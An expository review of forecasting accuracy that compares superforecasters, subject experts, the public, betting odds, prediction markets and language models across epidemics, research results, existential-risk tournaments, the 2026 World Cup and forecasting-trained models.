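Leech and Yagudin searched for every study that compared skilled forecasters with subject experts. They were 99% confident that forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple models, but found surprisingly few comparisons with experts. In most of those, the experts had aims besides accuracy or were too few to produce a good combined forecast. Only one, an unpublished extension of a published study, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3%. The review took one person about two weeks, so it may have missed some studies. *Assessing Near-Term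 Accuracy* reports that the two groups were also about equal in a later tournament on existential risks, based on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

Leech and Yagudin suggest, with only 33% confidence, that subject experts can match the best forecasters if they get basic training and are willing to forecast regularly. If so, comparisons between generalists and specialists partly reflect who has practiced forecasting. This would also fit the tournament's evidence that an hour of training improves calibration for a year.

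Warren Hatch of Good Judgment replied that most of the studies in the review didn't include superforecasters, and that combining superforecasters with experts produces the best results. His company has a commercial interest in both points, but he is right about the studies. The pool that beat the analysts' market gives some support to combining, since its algorithm put extra weight on expertise. But the algorithm also used past accuracy and test results, so Goldstein and colleagues' result can't show how much the weight on expertise contributed. Ruhl thinks tournaments can also be used to find out which experts can forecast, and that a record of scored forecasts identifies them more reliably than a PhD does.

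## Specialists against generalists on epidemics, research results and AI progress

The geopolitical tournaments recruited few people for their knowledge of a subject, so they provide little evidence about whether that knowledge improves forecasts. Specialists are easier to identify in technical fields, and researchers have asked specialists and other people the same questions about epidemics, experiments and AI. The specialists usually did better than the general public, but not reliably better than practiced forecasters or simple statistical rules.

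### Epidemics

In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public to make four predictions about the COVID-19 pandemic at the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). Participants gave a best estimate for each, and a range they were 75% sure would contain the true figure. The experts, whom the researchers found through social media, were epidemiologists, statisticians, mathematical modelers, clinicians and one virologist. Some of the public struggled with the instructions, so the main comparison is with the 524 members of the public who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test.

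| Prediction | Outcome | Experts' median | Numerate public's median | Experts' hit rate | Numerate public's hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 36% | 16% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 40% | 12% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.6 | 10 | 30 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 57% | 27% |

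The experts were overconfident. Their ranges contained 1.8 of the four outcomes on average, when calibrated ranges would have contained three, or 75%. But the numerate public's ranges contained only 0.7 on average, and the whole public sample's 0.5.

Expertise helped much more here than it did for the information-technology professionals McKenzie and his co-authors studied. One reason may be that two of the questions mostly tested existing knowledge. Scientists had already made preliminary estimates of how many infected people die, and Recchia and colleagues think the experts probably knew them. The number of UK deaths depended more on how the epidemic would develop, and the experts' typical estimate of it was only slightly better than the numerate public's. But the experts' ranges contained the outcome more than twice as often, probably because more experts allowed for a much worse epidemic.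 That looks like a real gain in calibration, although all four questions concerned one pandemic, so a single wrong assumption could make every answer wrong.

Specialists in modeling infectious disease were overconfident too. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed US experts in the field 13 times between February and May 2020. Recchia and colleagues checked some of the early forecasts. In mid-March, 18 modelers gave a combined 80% range of 10,500 to 81,500 for the number of US cases reported by March 29. The actual number was 139,061, higher than 15 of the 18 had thought possible.

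By early May, the modelers' range for US COVID-19 deaths in 2020 was 118,000 to 1.2 million, with a median of 256,000. Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, gave a range of 120,000 to 460,000, with a median of 197,000. The official count was 379,705. Both ranges contained it and the modelers' median was closer, but one outcome isn't enough to determine which group was better calibrated.

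The experts' advantage was smaller when everyone worked from the same data. In the summer of 2021, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues ran a public contest to forecast weekly cases and deaths up to four weeks ahead, on a website that showed entrants the latest figures (*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, 2024). Of the 90 entrants, 21 said they had professional experience in infectious disease modeling or a related field. The researchers combined each group's forecasts and checked the ranges in the combined forecasts for two weeks ahead.

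| Forecast | Experts' 50% ranges | Others' 50% ranges | Experts' 90% ranges | Others' 90% ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 46% | 31% | 77% | 54% |
| Deaths | 54% | 46% | 77% | 77% |

The experts were better calibrated on cases, but the contest lasted only 13 weeks, so the gap between 77% and 54% comes from three of them. On deaths, which group had the better overall score depended on whether the researchers scored the raw numbers or their logarithms. A forecast that combined both groups beat each group's own forecast on every one of these scores. (The researchers entered the contest themselves and made 22% of the forecasts.)

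In *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues (2021) set out to recruit people with a record of good forecasting, which neither of the other studies did. Their contest ran from January 2019 to March 2020, and 562 volunteers forecast 61 questions about 19 diseases, such as how many US states would have high levels of flu. Public-health professionals made up 54% of the entrants, and another 15% worked in other health fields. The entrants also included 132 skilled traders from the prediction market Hypermind, only 11 of whom reported any health background.

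Seven of the ten best forecasters had a health background, about the same share as among all entrants. Five were Hypermind traders, who made up less than a quarter of entrants. The winner was one of the five people who were both Hypermind traders and public-health professionals. This suggests that a record of skilled forecasting was a better sign of accuracy than a career in health, and that having both might be best. But ten people are too few to settle this, and the points system gave good forecasters more credit the more questions they answered, so the traders may have ranked higher partly because they answered more questions.

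The median entrant had a Brier score of 0.465 (squared errors summed over all answers), the same as someone who gave every possible answer an equal probability. A health background therefore didn't guarantee useful probabilities. The combined forecast, which gave more weight to people who updated often and had good records, scored 0.245 and beat every individual. It was also very well calibrated, with a miscalibration term of 0.0015 when forecasts were grouped in steps of 5 percentage points.

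Ebola specialists forecast the spread of an epidemic only as well as statistical models did. In *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 experts repeatedly during an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Most had worked in infectious disease for more than five years, and about half the interviews were with people who were in the affected area or had just left it. Each month, the experts estimated the probability that a district would have at least 2, 6, 10 or 20 cases.

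The experts' average forecast scored about the same as two mathematical models that used only each district's past cases, population and location. The models tended to be better at ranking districts by risk (discrimination). The experts overestimated the chance of small outbreaks. For December 2019 they gave the district of Mandima a 72% chance of at least two cases, and it had none. But they gave Beni no chance of 20 or more cases in January, when it had 22. The models had no information about local conflict or roads, so either the experts' knowledge of them was less useful than we might expect, or their errors in turning it into probabilities cancelled out the benefit.

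### Research results

Academics who advise a government on which policy will work best are in effect forecasting the result of an experiment. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) tested how well academics make such forecasts. Nearly 10,000 online workers, split across 18 conditions, pressed two keys alternately for 10 minutes and earned a point for each pair. Some conditions varied the pay rate, for example, while in others workers earned money for charity or saw how other workers had done. The researchers showed 208 academics, mainly economists and psychologists, the results for three conditions and asked them to forecast the average score in the other 15.

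No measure of expertise was associated with greater accuracy among the academics. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors. The least-cited academics were the most accurate, although the academics had expected highly cited colleagues to do better. Academics who had published on the idea behind a condition, such as delayed payment, were no better at forecasting that condition, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a reduction in error of more than about 5%. Those who had run studies with the same kind of online workers were no more accurate either.

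Averaging forecasts helped far more than choosing the right expert. An individual academic's forecasts were off by 169 points on average, compared with 114 for the average of five academics and 93 for the average of all 208.

The academics made smaller errors than undergraduates, business students and online workers, but all these groups were about equally good at ranking the conditions from least to most effective. The average forecast of the online workers had a correlation of 0.95 with the true order, against 0.83 for the academics. The online workers' mistake was to guess too low for nearly every condition.

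This resembles the difference between calibration and discrimination, although the forecasts were scores, not probabilities. Someone with a few past results could correct the online workers' low guesses, and someone who only wants to know which option to try first wouldn't need to.

DellaVigna and Pope also asked forecasters how many of their 15 forecasts would fall within 100 points of the result. Among students and online workers, the more confident people were more accurate, but this link was weaker among the academics. A forecaster's performance on other conditions predicted accuracy better than confidence did. DellaVigna and Pope used performance, effort and confidence to pick the most promising fifth of the undergraduates and doctoral students, who then beat the academics by 15% on conditions not used in the selection.

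Pressing keys for money is an artificial task, and the survey took only about 20 minutes. The researchers think experts might have an advantage in subjects with more institutional detail, such as health insurance. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) found little sign of one across all 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024 on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website for forecasting research results. The platform reports having more than 4,700 forecasters. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the field of the study didn't help, and more confident people were less accurate. Forecasters tended to expect larger effects than the experiments found.

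The specialists' advantage over statistical models is no clearer. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) bases the finding in its title on five studies, including the key-pressing experiment.

Expertise did help in one large contest. For *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, the Forecasting Collaborative (2023) gave teams of social scientists 39 months of US data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarization and racial bias. The teams chose which measures to forecast and predicted their monthly values for a year from May 2020. A sample of 802 members of the public received the same data.

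On average the 86 teams were no more accurate than the public or than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that a measure would stay at its historical average. They beat the public on four of the 12 measures and beat all three rules on only one. In a second round six months later, 120 teams of scientists with newer data did better, beating all three rules on five measures.

Among the scientists, though, teams were more accurate if they had scientific expertise in the topic, included members from several disciplines, used simpler models, or based their predictions on past data. Expertise may have mattered more here than in the key-pressing experiment because specialists can know more about a measure that researchers have tracked for years than about a new task. Teams also chose their own topics, so those that entered in their own field may just have been more careful. Only one of the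 best teams in the first round repeated its success in the second, which suggests that luck or the unusual events of the pandemic year had a large influence. The teams forecast single numbers without probabilities, so we can't measure their calibration.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most direct comparison of subject experts with superforecasters was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast threats from AI, nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics, and earned money for accurate forecasts and for explanations that persuaded others. A post by the institute lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while other accounts reverse the numbers.

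By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

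Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly, which suits such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and it didn't beat the trend rule.

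The two groups tied overall, but both underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the result that occurred. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and QuALITY is a test of questions about long texts. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for secondary-school students, and AI systems reached gold-medal level in it in July 2025.

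| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters were closer than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

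The superforecasters expected less technological progress than the experts in both fields, so their errors were smaller than the experts' on climate technology and larger on AI. The experts' higher AI forecasts are therefore weaker evidence of superior knowledge than they appear. Perhaps specialists expect a lot of progress in their own fields, and AI did progress a lot. This would fit Tetlock's finding that political experts overestimated the chance of change more than dilettantes did.

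### Do base rates fail for AI?

Good generalists usually start from a base rate and adjust it cautiously. This works well when the future resembles the past, as it did for most of the tournament's 38 questions, but badly when the underlying process is changing. AI developers were rapidly increasing the computing power behind their models, so a forecaster who relied on the past frequency of large jumps in test scores would have expected too few. US seasonal climate forecasters had a similar problem in 1995–98.

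The mistake may be using the wrong base rate, rather than using a base rate at all. "Scores will stay near their present level" and "scores will keep rising at their recent pace" are both based on the past, but they lead to very different forecasts in a fast-moving field. Subject knowledge could help a forecaster choose between them.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls AI a forecasting anomaly, a field where techniques that work elsewhere seem to break down. He writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of a set of famous mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes) before the end of the year, and AI did solve one.

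Alexander adds that some experts don't think there is a problem at all. A good statistical argument supports them, because the missed questions are correlated. If we treat each group's probabilities in the table as one person's and assume the four results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 500 by the experts' figures and 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters', which would favor the experts by a factor of about 65. But faster progress in language models probably raised all four results at once. In that case they count as little more than one question, and on any one of them the experts' probability was only two to four times the superforecasters'. A good forecaster will sometimes be surprised, and a single surprise about AI progress could cause misses on all four questions.

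People also remember the striking misses. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back at a survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Six years later, its author judged that, taken as a whole, they had been about right. (The survey included no superforecasters for comparison.)

The argument about linked questions is convincing for the tournament, where everyone stopped forecasting in October 2022. It explains less of the record that Alexander describes, because forecasters who underestimate progress one year can adjust the next. If they keep underestimating it, the more likely explanation is that they are adjusting too slowly.

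### Extinction forecasts and who took part

The groups disagreed much more about the distant future. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The gap was widest on AI. Few participants changed their minds after months of discussion, despite the payments for persuading others.

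The resolved questions don't help settle this dispute, because participants' accuracy on them had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks. Even if the more accurate forecasters had favored one side, that would have been indirect evidence, since someone who can predict a model's score in two years may not be able to predict what AI will do by 2100.

It also isn't clear how well the tournament's experts represent their fields. Commenters on the institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They also noted that 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where many people worry about extinction risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter suggested that experts willing to spend months debating extinction risks are probably more open to unusual ideas than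 their colleagues. This could have raised their forecasts for both AI progress and extinction risk. A participant complained that discussion moved slowly and took far more time than expected, which may help explain why so few people changed their minds.

### Forecasts of AI progress in 2026

In February 2026, the institute published a survey that asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI forecasts with ones superforecasters made in 2024. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Alexander wrote in November 2026 that AI forecasters already equaled or beat top human performance on traditional questions, including those on ForecastBench. All three groups therefore seem to have underestimated AI progress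 again, but this time the superforecasters were closest.

One likely reason is that forecasting is the superforecasters' own field. They know what makes a forecasting question easy, and many of them expected an early AI win because of how the benchmark works. They pointed out that many of its questions concern weather, sports and financial data, that the human forecasts date from 2024, and that researchers test several AI systems every two weeks, so one might pass by luck. These are specific points about the test, and they helped the superforecasters make a better forecast, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in playing down the milestone. Other superforecasters were more skeptical, and one expected the last stage of improvement to be "brutally hard" for AI.

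A clearer comparison will come in 2030, when the next group of tournament questions resolves. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

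## Sports forecasts and betting odds

Sport lets researchers test forecasters on many similar events in a short time. A football (soccer) match produces a result in about two hours, whereas researchers must wait until 2030 to score the next tournament questions about AI. Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (*LLM-SoccerArena*, 2026) point out that matches start at scheduled times, that nobody has to interpret the results, and that the big European leagues supply dozens of new matches each week. They recorded language models' forecasts before kickoff, so the results could not have been in any model's training data.

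Sport also has a stronger benchmark than most fields, because betting odds combine the judgments of bookmakers and their customers, who lose money when they are wrong. Bookmakers specialize in one narrow kind of question, so a forecaster who matches the odds has matched a specialist. But luck decides many matches, especially in football, where teams score few goals and often draw, so good and mediocre forecasters end up with similar scores.

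### Turning odds into probabilities

Decimal odds are the total payout per dollar staked on a winning bet. If the odds are fair, the probability of an outcome is one divided by its odds. Suppose a bookmaker offers 2.00 on a home win, 3.50 on a draw and 4.00 on an away win. The inverses are 50%, 28.6% and 25%, which add up to 103.6%. The extra 3.6 points are the bookmaker's margin. The usual way to remove it is to divide each inverse by the total, which gives about 48%, 28% and 24%.

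This method assumes that bettors lose the same share of their money on every outcome, here about 3.4 cents per dollar. Bettors have long lost a larger share on unlikely outcomes than on likely ones, a pattern called the favorite–longshot bias. Favorites win more often than their odds imply, and longshots less often.

Goto, Takeishi and Yairi (2026), in *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*, measured the bias in the odds of five bookmakers on 90,014 football matches from the 2012 to 2024 seasons. They raised each inverse to a power β before dividing by the total:

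probability = (1/odds)^β ÷ (sum of (1/odds)^β over all outcomes)

With β at 1, this is the usual method. A value above 1 moves probability from longshots to favorites. The best-fitting β was above 1 at all five bookmakers, from 1.06 at Pinnacle to 1.15 at Interwetten. The correction matters most in one-sided matches, as in this invented example:

| Outcome | Odds | Usual method | Corrected, β = 1.06 | Corrected, β = 1.15 |
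|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite wins | 1.20 | 79.9% | 81.8% | 84.3% |
| Draw | 7.00 | 13.7% | 12.6% | 11.1% |
| Outsider wins | 15.00 | 6.4% | 5.6% | 4.6% |

However, the bias seems weaker for draws, so a correction that treats every longshot alike predicts too few draws. For four of the five bookmakers, Goto and colleagues' model predicted significantly fewer draws than occurred, while the usual method was about right.

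These errors are small. Goto and colleagues scored several conversion methods that need no past results, using log loss, a proper scoring rule based on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The best and worst methods differed by little more than 0.001 at each bookmaker, on scores of about 1.00. So football odds are close to calibrated, with a modest bias against favorites.

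### Prediction markets by subject

Prediction markets cover politics, weather and entertainment as well as sport, so researchers can compare calibration across subjects on a single exchange. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analyzed 353 million trades on two large exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025. These are the results for Kalshi:

| Subject | ECE | Discrimination | Brier score |
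|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.117 | 0.147 | 0.119 |
| Entertainment | 0.022 | 0.087 | 0.160 |
| Finance | 0.016 | 0.083 | 0.156 |
| Weather | 0.016 | 0.057 | 0.172 |
| Sports | 0.008 | 0.063 | 0.185 |
| Crypto | 0.007 | 0.073 | 0.174 |

Political prices were by far the worst calibrated but had by far the best Brier score, because they distinguished much more sharply than sports prices between events that happened and events that didn't. The uncertainty term was almost the same for politics and sport (about 0.24 and 0.25), so the better score didn't come from political questions being closer to certain at the start. Perfect recalibration would lower the political score from 0.119 to about 0.095 but would barely change the sports score.

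This also explains how the study described in Semafor's *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy* could find Kalshi most accurate on elections and economic indicators and weaker on sports, while Le found sports prices to be among the best calibrated.

The political prices were too close to 50%. Le corrected them with a formula like the one Mandel and Barnes used on the Canadian analysts' forecasts, which had the same problem. For a political contract that traded at 70 cents about a week before the result, the corrected probability was about 83%. Sports prices needed little correction in the last two days before an event, but more than a month ahead they were nearly as compressed toward 50% as political prices, and the same formula would correct a 70-cent price to about 81%. On Polymarket, too, sports prices were close to calibrated and political prices were too close to 50%.

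The exact size of the political error is uncertain. Contracts on the same election win or lose together, and Le's figures give more weight to heavily traded contracts, so one big election can strongly affect the results. Treating each event as a single unit made the statistical errors about 50 times as large as a simple count of trades would imply. Politics still stood out, and prices were too cautious in most of the ten kinds of political contract Le examined.

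The favorite–longshot bias also depends on the subject. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) followed 2.48 million Polymarket accounts until March 2026. When every contract was counted equally, purchases below 10 cents lost 16% in politics and 15% in crypto. In sports, they gained 2%, which could be due to chance, and purchases at 90 cents or more lost about 0.2%. The usual pattern was absent from sports on Polymarket, although Goto and colleagues found it at every bookmaker. This may be because bookmakers set their own prices, while Polymarket users trade with one another.

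*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) found a much stronger bias on Kalshi up to April 2025, where people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. Leaving out the category that contains sports didn't change the results. But Kalshi's sports trading only took off in January 2025, so the data provide little evidence about sports.

Even a small calibration error can cause such losses when prices are low. If contracts that cost 5 cents win 4% of the time, buyers lose 20% of their money even though the price is off by only one percentage point. The size of the loss also depends on how researchers average. Across all subjects, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that longshots lost 6% when they weighted every contract equally and 19% when they weighted every dollar equally, but gained 4% when they grouped related contracts and weighted every group equally.

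Experience didn't protect traders from the bias. Traders at every level of experience lost money on longshots, and accounts that habitually bought longshots lost at about the same rate as everyone else. Accounts that habitually bought favorites earned less than other buyers of favorites.

### Experts and tipsters against the odds

In 2005, Patric Andersson, Jan Edman and Mattias Ekman published a study in which football experts and laypeople forecast which teams would get through the first round of the 2002 World Cup. Both groups did better than chance, but the experts were no more accurate than the laypeople and were overconfident. Someone who followed the official world rankings would have beaten most of the participants.

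This resembles the laboratory findings on confidence, but a single round of one tournament is a harsh test of expertise. In 2002, Argentina and the reigning champions, France, both went out in the first round. An upset like that lowers the accuracy of everyone who knew how strong the team was, so their errors are correlated and adding more participants doesn't make the result much more reliable.

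David Forrest and Robert Simmons found in 2000 that football tips in British newspapers were better than random picks but worse than always picking the home team. In 2009, Martin Spann and Bernd Skiera compared tipsters, betting odds and a prediction market on German league football. The odds and the market were about equally accurate, and both clearly beat the tipsters.

In 2007, ChiUng Song, Bryan Boulier and Herman Stekler compared experts, statistical models and the betting line on American football games from the 2000 and 2001 seasons. The experts and the models picked winners about equally well, and the betting line did better than both. Neither group could beat the line reliably enough to make a profit.

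Tipsters get the quick, clear results that the feedback account requires, but a tip such as "home win" contains no probability. Like the lawyers, they therefore get no feedback on their confidence, and these studies can't show how well calibrated they were. This makes their record weak evidence against the feedback account. The betting line is also unusually hard to beat because, like a share price, it already reflects much of what the experts know.

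### Why calibration matters to a bettor

A bettor makes money on average only when an outcome is more likely than its odds imply. The expected return on a dollar is the true probability times the decimal odds, minus one. For example, odds of 1.25 on a favorite are fair if it wins 80% of the time. If the true probability is 75%, the bet loses an average of 6.25 cents per dollar.

Suppose two equally accurate models both pick the favorite, one at 75% and the other at 90%, when the betting odds imply 80%. A bettor using the first model won't bet. Under the second model, the expected return is 12.5%, and the Kelly rule, a standard formula for choosing stakes, would have the bettor stake half of all their money. An overconfident model is therefore worse than no model here, because it leads the bettor to stake the most where its errors are largest.

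Conor Walsh and Alok Joshi compared choosing basketball prediction models by calibration with choosing them by accuracy. They trained models on several NBA seasons and placed simulated bets on one further season at published odds. Choosing the model by calibration gave an average return of +34.69%, while choosing it by accuracy gave −35.17%. In the best case, the returns were +36.93% and +5.56%, respectively.

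The direction of the result makes sense, but gains and losses that large from a single season probably owe much to luck and the rules for placing bets. The study also doesn't show that calibration is enough to make a profit. A bettor who copied perfectly calibrated odds would never find a bet worth making, and would lose the bookmaker's margin on average by betting anyway. To profit, a model needs information the odds don't contain, which is a matter of discrimination. Calibration keeps the bettor from wasting that information. Accuracy is also a weak baseline for choosing a model, and the Brier score would have been a stronger one.

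### Language models at the 2026 World Cup

Schröder and colleagues had seven general-purpose models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup. They varied whether a model could search the web, how they prompted it for the forecast, and how long before the match it answered, for a total of 8,736 forecasts. Their Brier score adds the squared errors for a home win, a draw and an away win, so a forecaster who gives each outcome a probability of one third scores 0.667.

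Two hours before kickoff, with web search, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the seven models, scoring 0.497 against 0.498 for the bookmakers' final odds. The other six models did slightly worse than the odds, scoring between 0.500 and 0.529. Gemini's first place is weak evidence that it is better than the others, because one of seven similar models has to come first. A day before kickoff, none of the 21 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant.

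Web search mattered more than the choice of model, improving the average score a day before the match from 0.535 to 0.512. Part of the gain may come from reading the odds, since models with search mentioned odds or betting markets in their explanations about 60 percentage points more often than models without it. Matching the bookmakers is much less impressive if the models looked up the odds first. The forecasts made without search are a better test of what the models knew about football, and those were clearly better than guessing but worse than the odds.

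Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, ran a similar test with four models, all with web search. They also had the models place imaginary bets of up to $100 a match. The four models made the same pick in 92% of the matches, and their probabilities followed the betting market's almost exactly. The calibration figures are for each model's most likely outcome:

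| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | Return on bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | 0.116 | −18.1% |
| Grok | 0.4706 | 0.097 | +10.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4729 | 0.111 | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | 0.068 | +3.7% |
| Betting market | 0.4688 | not given | no bets |

No model beat the market's Brier score. Gemini had the best calibration but the worst Brier score, so the two measures again ranked forecasters differently. All four models were underconfident, as their picks won more often than their stated probabilities implied. But the models nearly always picked favorites, and in this tournament favorites won slightly more often than their odds implied, so all four results may reflect the same luck.

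The returns fit Walsh and Joshi's argument only partly. Claude had the worst calibration and lost money, but Gemini had the best calibration and earned less than Grok or GPT-5.5. Ding and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how the models used the odds. Claude cited the betting market in every forecast but bet against the market's favorite 58% of the time, and those bets lost 24%. Betting $100 on the favorite in every match would have made $1,041, more than any model made.

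### Confidence and shared errors

A model's stated confidence helped identify its more accurate forecasts, but not the more accurate models. Schröder and colleagues asked each model how confident it was in each forecast as a whole, apart from the probabilities, and ranked the forecasts by confidence within each model and version of the test. In the most confident group, the average Brier score was 0.423 and the models' picks were right 73% of the time, compared with 0.620 and 50% in the least confident group.

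In Shianifar and Faiud's *AI World Cup 2026* (2026), ten AI assistants each predicted the whole tournament before it began. Their average confidence in the group-stage matches ranged from 61% to 73%, but was almost unrelated to how many results they got right. Mistral Medium 3.5 was the most confident and got 43 of the 72 right, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 46 with an average confidence of 65%. A user could reasonably ask one model which of its forecasts it is surest about, but higher average confidence is not a good reason to choose one model over another.

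Averaging several models helped much less than averaging people usually does. Schröder and colleagues found a correlation of 0.943 between the models' probabilities, and the average of all seven forecasts improved on a typical model by only 0.005. The models also made the same mistakes. Before the tournament, each of the seven models forecast the group winners in four versions of the test. All 28 forecasts had Portugal winning its group, but Colombia won it.

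### How little 104 matches can show

In Schröder and colleagues' test, the difference between Gemini and the final odds was 0.001, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.008. Statistical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing the margin of error from about 0.007 to 0.001 would take roughly 5,000 matches, or nearly 50 World Cups. The test rules out a large gap between the best model and the bookmakers, but it doesn't show which is better.

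Calibration is even harder to measure with so few matches. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster's picks fell evenly into five bins of about 21 matches, and each pick had a 60% chance of being right. Luck alone would produce an average gap of about 8.5 percentage points between the forecast probabilities and the actual results, or an ECE of about 0.085. The four models in Ding and colleagues' study had ECEs between 0.068 and 0.116, so their calibration may not have differed. Their returns are just as uncertain, since GPT-5.5 placed only 55 bets and Claude 73.

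Small choices by researchers can also affect scores more than the choice of model does. The two studies scored the betting market on the same 104 matches, but one got 0.498 and the other 0.469, a gap more than twice as wide as the spread among Ding and colleagues' four models. Ding and colleagues used early odds, mostly from one bookmaker, which should if anything be worse than the final odds of many. The gap more likely comes from how the teams recorded results. Schröder and colleagues counted every match that was level after 90 minutes as a draw. Ding and colleagues describe the same rule, but discuss it only for matches that went to a penalty shootout, so they may have counted matches decided in extra time as wins.

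### General models and models built for one sport

Developers have long built statistical models for a single sport, and these can be well calibrated. *Inferring Events from Time Series using Language Models* (2025) checks the model that the broadcaster ESPN uses to estimate each team's chance of winning. The model's probabilities at the start of games closely matched how often teams won. But this result covers only calibration, and a forecast that used only base rates could be equally well calibrated.

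The World Cup studies don't settle whether such specialists beat general-purpose models. Schröder and colleagues left out forecasts from the sports-data company Opta and five established football models because they couldn't confirm when the forecasts had been made or reproduce them faithfully. None of the three World Cup tests included a language model fine-tuned on football. The only specialist opponent was the betting market, whose odds the general-purpose models could look up.

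## Experiments that train language models to forecast

The World Cup studies tested general-purpose models as released. Developers can also fine-tune a model to forecast, using thousands of questions about politics, business and other subjects. Like a superforecaster, such a model has practice at forecasting but no special training in any one field.

The trained models are much better calibrated than before training, and somewhat better at discrimination. However, correcting a model's output probabilities, which takes little compute, can produce much of the same gain, and the improvement doesn't always carry over to new kinds of questions.

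### How the training works

To train a language model to forecast, developers first collect questions about events that happened after its training data ends. The outcomes are known but aren't in the training data, so the model has to forecast them. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used one language model to write up to three questions from each of about 248,000 news articles. A typical question is who will be the new prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date. A second model rejected 60% of the questions, usually because the article didn't clearly settle the answer. Over 40% of the questions it selected gave away the answer in their wording. Training on unfiltered questions made the forecasts worse, perhaps because the model learned to look for such giveaways. About 52,000 questions remained after filtering.

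The model also needs news, but only news from before the forecast date. Ordinary web search is risky because publishers update old articles and search engines rank pages using what happened later. Chandak and colleagues therefore searched a stored archive of dated articles and used nothing from the last month before each question's resolution date. Even these older articles raised accuracy by 9–18%. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by having the model forecast events that haven't happened yet. Each evening the system collects questions due to resolve the next day and stores the model's forecasts. The next evening it looks up the results and trains the model on them. Three open models improved in accuracy and calibration this way, though only on forecasts one day ahead.

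The model reads the question and the evidence, writes out its reasoning and states a probability. The developers score that probability with a proper scoring rule. Some teams use the Brier score and others use the log score. Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems, found training more stable with the Brier score, possibly because it limits the penalty for a single confident mistake.

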